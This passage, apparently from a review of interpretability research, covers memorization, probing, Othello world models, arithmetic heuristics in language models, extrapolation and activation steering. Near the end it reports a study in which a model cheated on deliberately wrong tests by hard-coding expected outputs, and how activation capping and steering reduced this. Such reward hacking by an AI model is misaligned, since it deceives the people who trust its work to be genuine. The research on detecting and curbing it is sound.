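Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 for random labels in its own transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.00 in an adapter added to a Qwen model. The number therefore depends on the model, the data and the training. All these measurements are lower bounds, because a model might store more with longer or better training.

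Even by the highest of these estimates, a model could store only a small fraction of a modern training set verbatim. A model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. If ordinary text takes about 4 bits per token, that is enough for about 7 billion tokens, or 0.05 percent of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. This calculation extrapolates from models with at most 20 million weights.

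Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. The loss on new text rose as the data approached that point and fell rapidly beyond it. This is double descent with a growing dataset instead of a growing model. One possible explanation is that a full model has to save space by storing what passages have in common.

Full capacity cannot be the only reason models generalize, however. The complete table of sums modulo 113 contains about 87,000 bits, which about 24,000 weights could store at 3.6 bits each. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed had several times that many weights, but when trained with weight decay, it still replaced its memorized answers with the circular method.

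Morris and colleagues also found that reproducing a training passage does not prove that a model memorized it. Models trained on enough text without duplicates could complete training passages only about as often as passages they had never seen, so the successful completions came from general patterns in language. This does not apply to text that occurs many times in the training data, such as a famous quotation, which a model may have memorized.

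### When memorizing a rare case helps

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes has to memorize to generalize well. He calls an example's label memorized if the model is likely to give that label when the example is in the training data, but unlikely to when it is not. The memorization score is the difference between the two probabilities, so if they are 95 and 20 percent, the score is 0.75.

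Suppose 10,000 training photographs of animals include one kiwi, a flightless bird that looks rather like a small mammal. The model can't learn from the other photographs to label it "bird". If kiwis also make up one in 10,000 new photographs, memorizing this label can reduce the error rate by 0.01 percentage points. That is very little, but a large collection may contain thousands of kinds of image that occur only once.

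Some of these images will be outliers unlike anything the model sees again, so memorizing them doesn't help. But a single example isn't enough to distinguish an outlier from a member of a rare group, so the model has to memorize both to get the rare groups right. It also has to memorize some wrongly labelled images, provided the given label is still the most likely one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that when many labels are wrong, memorizing them can do more harm than good.

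Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. Feldman assumes that a learner can only guess the label of a group it has not seen, so the benefit of fitting these examples would be smaller if groups resembled each other.

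In 2020 Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by training many networks on random subsets of image collections. Each image was in some subsets and missing from others, so they could compare networks trained with it to networks trained without it. They used this comparison to estimate the image's memorization score and its effect on every test image. They reported that memorization significantly improved accuracy on several standard collections. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, notes that some memorized examples have no significant effect on any test image.

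Memorizing an example can therefore help a model generalize. The kiwi's label counts as memorized because the model could not infer it from the other photographs, but storing it can help the model label new kiwis correctly. This works only if the model treats new kiwis like the stored one, an assumption that Feldman calls coupling. The enlarged linear model stored each exception through a private input, so it had no coupling and got new exceptions wrong.

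A general method can also depend on memorized material, since a model can apply the slope formula to new points only if it has memorized the formula. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine memorized rare cases to handle combinations they have not seen. Whether a memorized example helps with a new case depends on which features the network used to store it, and a list of influential documents does not show those features.

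## What the inside of a network reveals about its method

Researchers can record and change any activation while a network works on a problem. This lets them check whether the network computes the intermediate results that a particular method requires, such as the carry in a sum. It is hard to find out which activations matter and what they represent.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. One such fact is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which determines the form of the verb. The verb after "the keys to the cabinet" must be plural because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether a language model represents this fact, researchers record its activations just before the verb in many sentences and train a probe to predict whether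 the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

A model may not use the information that an activation pattern carries. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore say that a pattern represents a fact only if it carries the information and the model's behaviour depends on it. Testing for that dependence requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with the one that the network computed for a different input. If an activation taken from "the key to the cabinets" makes the model continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are", that activation influences the choice of verb.

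Interventions can also help explain mistakes. When a model writes a singular verb after a plural subject, researchers can check whether the probe's output at that point is "singular", and whether changing the activation to "plural" corrects the verb. If both are true, the model probably applied the agreement rule correctly to a subject it had misclassified.

Probes can learn shortcuts too. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study by Levinstein and Herrmann that tested probes trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something that only accompanied truth in their training examples, such as whether a sentence was a simple positive one of the kind found on Wikipedia.

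### A board inside an Othello network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, but the network received only the squares played, without the board or the rules.

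After a network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move in new games was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another network on games that never began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the share of squares that the probes got wrong at the best layer.

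| Type of probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network shows why a successful probe is weak evidence. Its moves were almost always illegal, yet the probes recovered much of the board from it, compared with a baseline of always guessing "empty", which would be wrong on 47 percent of squares. But the nonlinear probe did hardly any better than the linear one on this network, so its success on the trained network was not due to the probe computing the board itself.

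To test whether the trained network used the board state encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's prediction for that square changed, such as from white to black. They repeated this layer by layer because later layers otherwise restored part of the original board. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. Freeborn stresses that this worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, which is hard to explain by memorized move sequences.

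The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), led by Neel Nanda, analyzed the same network and found that linear probes succeed when trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Let $m$ be 1 if it does and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when the product $ms$ is 1 and white when it is −1. A probe with a hidden layer can compute this product, but a linear probe can't, because no weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ gives it, for the same reason that no weighted sum gives the exclusive or in the red-pixel example.

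Describing discs as "mine" and "theirs" suits the task, because the rules are the same for both players. Researchers who tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network barely represented the board. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since applied new probing methods to several other language models.

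According to Millière and Buckner, later work suggests that the network works out the board by combining many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than by following a single consistent algorithm. The resulting prediction is usually right. They still credit the network with a world model in a minimal sense, because its activations mirror the board and its moves depend on those activations. But they doubt that this model is coherent overall, and they see no evidence that the network uses it to plan ahead.

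The number of local rules a network uses doesn't by itself show that its method is poor, since the rules of Othello are local too. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of opposing discs runs from the chosen square to one of the player's own discs. An Othello board allows only about 1,000 combinations of starting square, direction and length of line. Given the correct board state, a network that checked each combination separately would never make an illegal move. The conflicts between the network's rules are better evidence against a coherent model.

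### Neurons that respond to patterns in numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how ordinary language models do arithmetic. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They used only problems that the model solved and numbers that it handles as a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B).

To find the parts that mattered, they patched in activations from another problem, such as 21 + 17, one part at a time. Suppose that patching a part changes the probability of the right answer (158) from $p$ to $p^*$, and that of the other problem's answer (38) from $q$ to $q^*$. The effect of the part is then

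$$E=\frac12\left(\frac{p}{p^*}+\frac{q^*}{q}\right)-1.$$

If patching lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.011, the effect is $(4+11)/2-1=6.5$. The measure helps rank parts, but it does not show how often the answer changes. If the probability of 38 rose from one in a million to ten in a million, that would add 4.5 to the effect, although the model would still almost never answer 38.

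In Llama3-8B, a few components copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. Probes could read the answer there with high accuracy only from layer 16 onwards, in the second half of the network. When the activations of all parts outside this circuit were replaced with their averages, the circuit alone scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 (every part averaged) to 1 (the intact model). Within its later layers, about 200 neurons (individual hidden units) per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough.

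Many of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern in the numbers. One is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers lies in a certain range, or when the result has a certain remainder or pattern of digits. The table shows how such neurons could produce 158. Its first rule comes from the study, and the others are invented. For simplicity, each rule adds one point to the score of every number that fits it.

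| Rule | 148 | 155 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all four rules, and no single rule is enough to identify it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order. To test the idea, they switched off all neurons of one type and compared the model's accuracy on problems that fitted that type with its accuracy on problems that did not. They conclude that the combined heuristics explain most of the model's accuracy, and already did so early in training. In the small modular-addition networks, by contrast, a general circuit replaced the method learned first.

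An automatic procedure assigned 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. But it required only a little over 60 percent overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and the problems expected to activate that type, so many of the neurons may do something more complicated than their assigned types describe.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic researchers found that Claude splits addition in a similar way (Lindsey and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimates the sum, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists this work among the alternative accounts of how models add.

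Suppose one path estimates that the sum is between 88 and 97, and the other finds that its last digit is 5. The answer is 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the network can combine the two paths instead of carrying, and the estimate needs to be right only to within about five. If the estimate is too far off, the answer will be wrong by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105, so an excess of such errors would be a sign of this method. The method also extends poorly to longer numbers, because the estimate for a twelve-digit sum would still have to be right to within about five unless the network had further paths for the middle digits.

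When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its training text contains many explanations of that method, so it could learn to explain it separately from learning to add. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it computes internally.

The steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer are different, because the model can use them in later steps. But Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether these steps are logically valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

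### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified method, in which language models represent numbers as points on a helix, or spiral, and add them with a version of the circular method from the modular-addition networks. A number's position along the helix gives its size, and its angle gives a remainder.

If the helix makes one turn every ten numbers, each unit adds 36 degrees. The number 36 has an angle of 216 degrees, because its last digit is 6, and 59 has an angle of 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the angle for a last digit of 5. The position along the helix indicates a sum of about 95.

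The researchers found that a helix for the sum, with only nine parameters, described the activations at some layers better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They found that the model builds this helix in layers 14 to 18 and reads the answer from it in layers 19 to 27. They take the helix for the sum, which appears in three models, as compelling evidence that all three use the circular method, but that conclusion goes too far. If a model represents every number as a helix, any method that arrives at the sum, including a bag of heuristics, could leave a helix for the sum in the activations.

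The two accounts may also partly describe the same computation. A neuron for results ending in 5 could respond to one angle of the helix, and a neuron for results between 150 and 180 to one stretch of it. An intervention could help distinguish the accounts. If a model adds angles, increasing the first number's angle by 36 degrees should raise the last digit of the answer by one in every sum, with 9 becoming 0. If separate neurons cover separate patterns, the same change would probably work for some sums and fail for others.

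### Symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem appears as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4 percent of 2,520 multiplications written as symbols, 96.9 percent written as code and 65.3 percent written as word problems. They ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each form, and the three lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

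Next they took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers infer that the failures come mostly from incorrect activations in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit.

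However, the copied activations came from a run on the same numbers and from layers in which the answer emerges, so they may have supplied the answer. The failed run could have gone wrong earlier, for instance when picking the numbers out of the story. The result shows that the later layers can use the same neurons to write the answer in all three forms, but not where the failures begin.

It is also uncertain whether the shared neurons do exactly the same job in each form. On average, 30.6 percent of them were assigned exactly the same types in all three forms, ranging from 20.1 percent for multiplication to 53.9 percent for addition. This test is strict because a neuron can have several types. The average overlap between a neuron's types in two forms was 0.75, where 1 means identical, which is well above chance.

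### The same output from different structures

Two networks can give the same answers and still be organized very differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) suggests that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". These store one regularity in several disconnected pieces (fractured) and let behaviours that should be independent affect each other (entangled). The paper challenges the belief that internal representations improve as models grow.

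Two programs can draw the same symmetrical face in different ways. Suppose one stores the left half and mirrors it, while the other stores each half separately and has some settings that affect both an eye and the mouth. Their pictures are identical, so comparing them doesn't show how the programs differ. But if someone widens the left eye, the first program widens the right eye too, while the second widens only the left and may bend the mouth. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more generally that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still differ under intervention.

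The reversal experiments probably produced an example of fracture, because the repaired models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. Freeborn gives three reasons to expect such patchworks. Large networks can represent very many of them. Training improves a network in small steps, so it often reaches a patchwork before a unified solution. Once the loss is low, little pushes the network to reorganize unless training includes something like weight decay.

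He also shows how a designer can supply the missing structure. He fitted two models to the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One related the planet's position in the sky directly to the date, and it reproduced the observations without representing an orbit. The other was built to describe the orbit as an ellipse, so its compact description came partly from the designer. It estimated the ellipse's eccentricity, or departure from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

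Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis is about a tendency, so single examples can't prove or refute it. The modular-addition circuit shows that ordinary training can produce a unified method, and language models share neurons between symbols, words and code, which suggests some reuse. Redundant copies may even be useful if one part fails.

A more basic objection is that a representation can look tangled only because of how researchers describe it. A network's representation of the Othello board looked tangled until researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Anyone who calls a representation fractured would first need to show that no equally simple change of description makes it orderly.

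### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues treat a bag of heuristics as an alternative to an algorithm, but whether it also counts as an algorithm depends on the definition. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations that turn inputs into outputs. A few thousand neurons whose effects add up meet this definition, so on this view, enough heuristics with enough overlap are an inelegant algorithm for numbers up to 1,000.

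Eberle and colleagues add that algorithms consist of parts that can be reused and recombined to solve larger problems. The arithmetic neurons only partly meet this condition. The model reuses them across several forms of the same problem, but roughly 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation are unique to that operation. There is also no sign that the model could apply them repeatedly, column by column, to longer numbers.

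Millière and Buckner use a different distinction, taken from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A content-specific computation depends on the particular things it deals with, as when a network links "Curiosity killed the" to "cat". Other computations apply the same procedure whatever the content, like a rule of logic. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 seems clearly content-specific, but so is recalling from memory that 6 + 9 is 15, which column addition relies on. The distinction therefore has to apply to the whole procedure, not to its smallest parts.

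Sceptics set a higher standard. Millière and Buckner name Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) among the critics who attribute the success of language models to memorization and shallow pattern matching. A related view is that only a compact, reusable model of a subject counts as understanding it. Freeborn takes a milder position. He requires an internal model that tracks a real regularity without memorizing it and that yields reliable predictions, and he treats understanding as a matter of degree. One of his tests is whether answers stay the same under irrelevant changes. Another is compression. If $H$ is the learned rule, $D$ the data and $L$ the length of a description in bits, the rule compresses the data when

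$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D).$$

Methods for addition can be compared roughly by how many bits each takes to state. There are 500,500 pairs of whole numbers, counting both orders, whose sum is at most 999. A table of all the answers takes about 5 million bits, at 10 bits each. If 3,200 heuristics took 30 bits each and together gave every answer correctly, they would take 96,000 bits, about a fiftieth as much. Column addition needs a table of 200 digit sums, or about 1,000 bits, and some short instructions. By this measure, the heuristics are much more compact than memorization but much less compact than column addition.

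The exact figures depend on the code, as they did in the theory of compression bounds, so it is more informative to look at how the description grows as the numbers get longer. For sums up to 999,999, the table of answers would need about a million times as many entries, and a method whose neurons each cover a range of 30 numbers would need 1,000 times as many neurons, while column addition would stay the same. Researchers could therefore train models on increasingly long numbers and count the neurons the circuit needs. If the count levelled off while accuracy stayed high, that would indicate a general procedure.

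Without such a test, the standard for understanding is very easy to meet. Freeborn trained a small network on numerical values at 262,144 points in and around a doughnut-shaped surface. The surface it learned had exactly one hole, although nothing in its training referred to holes, and he counts this as understanding that property. But anyone could reconstruct the same hole from a stored list of the points. The network differs from such a list in having only 4,481 weights, one for every 58 points.

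Other experiments show that the same network can contain both heuristics and general procedures. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that Wu et al. (2025) trained to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as "a = 5, b = a, c = b". It began with shallow heuristics and later developed a mechanism that worked for any variables and values.

They also cite 2025 evidence that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, which other parts of the model override when the logical conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. Such a model would have the general rule and still give the wrong answer to "All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Can penguins fly, if both statements are true?" Switching off the conflicting parts should restore the logical answer, so interventions could reveal the rule when a test score could not.

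## What happens when activations leave their usual range

Training adjusts a network's weights only through the activations that the training examples produce. Unusual inputs can produce different activations, and so can researchers who edit activations directly. The training data do not determine how the next layer responds to these activations, so it is hard to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs. This also complicates the evidence from experiments in which researchers change activations to learn how a network works.

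### A weight that the data never tested

Suppose a hidden unit computes $\max(0, z-5)$, where $z$ is an incoming activation, and passes the result on with a weight $w$. If $z$ never exceeds 4 in training, the unit outputs zero for every example. Changing $w$ slightly then has no effect on the loss, so training on these data doesn't move $w$ from its random starting value. If a new input raises $z$ to 8, the unit outputs 3 and adds $3w$ to the next layer. With a starting value of $w=0.5$, it adds 1.5, which could change the answer.

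Weight decay limits the effect because it shrinks $w$ even when the data do not. If every training step multiplies $w$ by 0.9999, $w$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.00002 after 100,000 steps. The unit is then harmless at $z=8$. With a tenth of that decay, $w$ would still be about 0.18.

Weight decay can't remove weights that the network needs in the usual range, and these weights may also have unexpected effects outside it. Suppose two activations $a$ and $b$ are always equal in training. The combinations $a$, $10a-9b$ and $(a+b)/2$ then give identical results. If a new input makes $a=2$ and $b=1$, they give 2, 11 and 1.5. Weight decay favours $(a+b)/2$ because its weights are smallest, so the result is at least moderate, but the training data provides no evidence that 1.5 is right.

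Most language models also use some form of normalization, which rescales a vector of activations to a fixed overall size before it enters a layer. Multiplying all the activations by ten therefore doesn't change the layer's input. But one activation can still become very large compared with the others. In a vector of 4,096 activations, a single normalized value can reach about 64, so normalization alone would not keep $z$ below 5.

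### How networks respond to unusual inputs

ReLU networks, which set negative results to zero, compute functions made of a finite number of straight pieces. If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually reaches the last piece, where the output follows a straight line. In 2021 Keyulu Xu and colleagues showed that trained ReLU networks quickly approach such straight lines outside the training range. For example, a network that learned $x^2$ from inputs between 0 and 3 might output 9 at $x=3$ and continue from there with a slope of about 6. At $x=10$ it would output about 51 instead of 100.

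Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' outputs often drift towards a constant on very unusual inputs. The constant is usually close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess assigns each category a probability equal to its share of the training labels. For a model trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, it is the average of the training answers. Because a straight line can continue to extreme values, one might have expected confident mistakes on these inputs instead.

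The researchers tested this on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise, blurring, and sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. Outputs generally moved closer to the best constant guess as the test sets became easier to distinguish. A classifier could show this pattern just because all its scores shrank towards zero. However, some of the models predicted both a number and its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew rather than shrank, as the best constant guess requires.

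The only text dataset, a collection of Amazon reviews, provides weaker evidence. To make the change in the data larger, the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so the outputs on these reviews would probably have been closer to the constant anyway.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to a loss of signal. Activations from training inputs lie mostly along the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond strongly. Activations from unusual inputs lie partly along other directions, so each layer passes on less of them. If each of ten successive layers passed on 80 percent of the usual signal, about 11 percent would be left. The output then depends mainly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers computed what their networks would output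 with no signal at a late layer, the result was close to the best single guess for all inputs. Networks with and without normalization showed similar trends.

It is less clear why the biases should add up to the best guess. In a simplified network with one bias at the end, the researchers prove that the bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. This bias matches the best guess only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

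The drift and the straight-line result are compatible because they concern different kinds of unusual input. The straight-line result describes inputs whose values keep growing in size, whereas most of the unusual images had unfamiliar content but pixel values in the ordinary range. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when every input value doubles, and the theorem that Kang and colleagues prove for such networks assumes inputs of limited size. Inputs with familiar content but very large values could therefore still produce extreme outputs.

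Some altered images were also exceptions to the drift toward a constant output. Adversarial examples of handwritten digits produced larger activations than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant. In networks that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring caused the usual drift, but scattering extreme pixel values over the photographs led the networks to predict higher ages. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise strengthened a cue the networks were using, and blurring weakened it.

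Developers can use the drift by choosing a training objective for which the best constant guess is a cautious action. Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 for naming the right one of ten equally common categories, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same category gives an average reward of $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$, so the best constant guess is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became more unusual. They avoided many errors this way, but they did not generalize to the images on which they abstained.

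### Measuring how far an edit goes

Steering changes an activation vector $h$ to

$$h+\alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often obtain $v$ by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another, such as rude text from polite text.

The length of an edit is a poor guide to how unusual the result is, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An edit of length 1 is then 0.1 standard deviations in the first direction, which is hardly noticeable, and 10 in the second, which would practically never occur naturally. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

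$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. If the activation starts at the average, the two edits move it to distances of 0.1 and 10.

Mahalanobis distance treats normal activations as a single cloud around their average, which can be misleading when they lie on a curve. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a ring. Their average is the centre of the ring, which has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while each day has a distance of about 1.4. The centre therefore counts as the most normal activation, even though no day is represented there.

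### What stronger steering costs

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured steering's effect on a model's preference separately from its effect on the model's ability. They took two valid answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio of the answers' probabilities measures the model's preference, and the sum measures its ability to give a valid answer. If steering changed the probabilities from 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.09 and 0.01, the ratio would rise from 1 to 9, but the sum would fall from 0.6 to 0.1.

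In two models, with 9 and 7 billion weights, preference at first changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength $\alpha$ and then levelled off. Ability was highest near $\alpha=0$ and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. The researchers saw similar curves when they scaled up changes to the weights instead of adding a vector to the activations.

Xu and colleagues explain the decline using the activation manifold, the region that activations occupy on ordinary inputs. They assume that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from this region. Formulas based on this assumption fit the measured curves closely, but formulas based on other causes of a smooth decline could fit too. Some of the decline may also come from the measure, which sums the probabilities of two fixed reviews. Steering can lower this sum by making other valid reviews more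 probable, even if the model's ability hasn't declined.

Steering can also fail to produce the intended effect. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. Two of the methods insert vectors into activations. Many models did not improve on the intended tasks, and some got worse.

### Curved and straight paths

If normal activations lie on a curve, moving an activation in a straight line can take it off the curve, even when the start and end points are both on it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer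 to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. The table shows the total distance, summed along the path, between these outputs and the model's unedited outputs.

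| Answers | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved paths kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones. In a small model that predicts video of a car climbing a hill, points halfway along a straight path produced blurred cars. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model lists of random numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. When they steered the model's predictions in a straight line towards a mean of 700, the predictions were spread much too widely by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve preserved the spread better.

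Both kinds of path end at the same activation, so the curve helps only with the points in between. If someone wants to change Monday to Thursday and doesn't need to pass through Tuesday, these results give no reason to prefer the curve. The method also needs labelled examples with a known order, which traits such as honesty or politeness do not obviously have.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, trained a small network to find the curved paths so that they didn't have to label the prompts. On the same four tasks, the network's paths gave more natural outputs than the earlier methods for weekdays and months but less natural outputs for letters and ages. The researchers regard the curve as a useful approximation and don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since each task provides only a few hundred facts in about 21 wordings each.

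Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the outputs, searching for activations that would make them change naturally from one answer to the next. The paths they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, but far from perfectly. In the case of ages, the $R^2$ was 0.47, against 0.24 for the straight line. An edited activation can evidently produce fairly natural outputs without lying close to the curve.

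### Capping an activation

Adding the same vector everywhere also changes activations that caused no problem. Capping changes an activation only when it goes too far in a chosen direction. If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is the threshold, the capped activation is

$$h-\max(0,\,v^{\top}h-\tau)\,v.$$

With a cap of $\tau=5$, an activation that reaches 3 in the direction $v$ stays at 3, and one that reaches 8 drops to 5. Subtracting $3v$ from every activation would also reduce the 8 to 5, but would needlessly reduce the 3 to 0.

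In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used capping to stop a model from exploiting automatic tests. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. Without intervention, it cheated on 27 percent of these problems and solved 75 percent of the original ones. Capping along a direction associated with cheating reduced the cheating rate to 3 percent or lower, with no significant loss of ability on the original problems.

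The best result, however, came from adding a vector to every activation while the model reasoned. The model then never cheated and solved 82 percent of the original problems. The researchers had optimized this vector while adding it to the activations, so they may have found one that the later layers handle well. A written instruction not to cheat also worked, with a cheating rate of 2 percent.

These results come from one model and mainly one kind of task, and differences of two or three percentage points are too small to rank the methods. The results also do not show that activations must stay in their normal range for a model to keep its abilities. Meek and colleagues set the threshold to separate cheating from other reasoning, and the model had produced the activations above it naturally.

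### Patches that create impossible combinations

Activation patching can combine values that never occur together, although it seems safer than steering because the inserted values come from a real run of the network. Suppose a network marks a plural subject with two activations, $a$ and $b$, which are both near 1 for plurals and near −1 for singulars. A researcher who patches only $a$ from a singular sentence into a plural one creates the pair $(-1, 1)$, a new combination of two ordinary values. A unit that computes $\max(0, b-a-1)$ outputs 0 whenever $a$ and $b$ are equal but outputs 1 after this patch, so the patch could change the network's answer through a weight that never affected its answers on the data.

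The Mahalanobis distance detects this case. If both activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.99, the normal pair $(1,1)$ has a distance of 1 and the patched pair a distance of about 14.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2025) distinguishes harmless from pernicious departures from normal activations. A departure is harmless if it lies in directions that do not affect the network's behaviour, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally silent, like the unit in the example. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, automates this distinction. It uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each patched activation is from normal. If the distance is large, the software classifies the patch as harmless when its effect is small and as pernicious when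 its effect is large.

The size of the effect is a crude criterion because a patch that changes only the intended variable should also have a large effect. The check would also miss an activation at the centre of a ring. It can identify patches that need a closer look, but it can't prove that their results are artefacts.

Nadaf also ranked the parts of two reward models in two ways, by each part's direct contribution to the final score and by the effect of patching that part. The rankings had correlations of −0.26 and −0.03, so a part's contribution did not predict the effect of patching it. Nadaf thinks other pathways may compensate when one part changes. Unnatural combinations of activations could also have contributed to the mismatch.

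### The right answer from a different computation

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares an edit that changes a value the model uses in its calculation to one that only makes a certain answer more likely.

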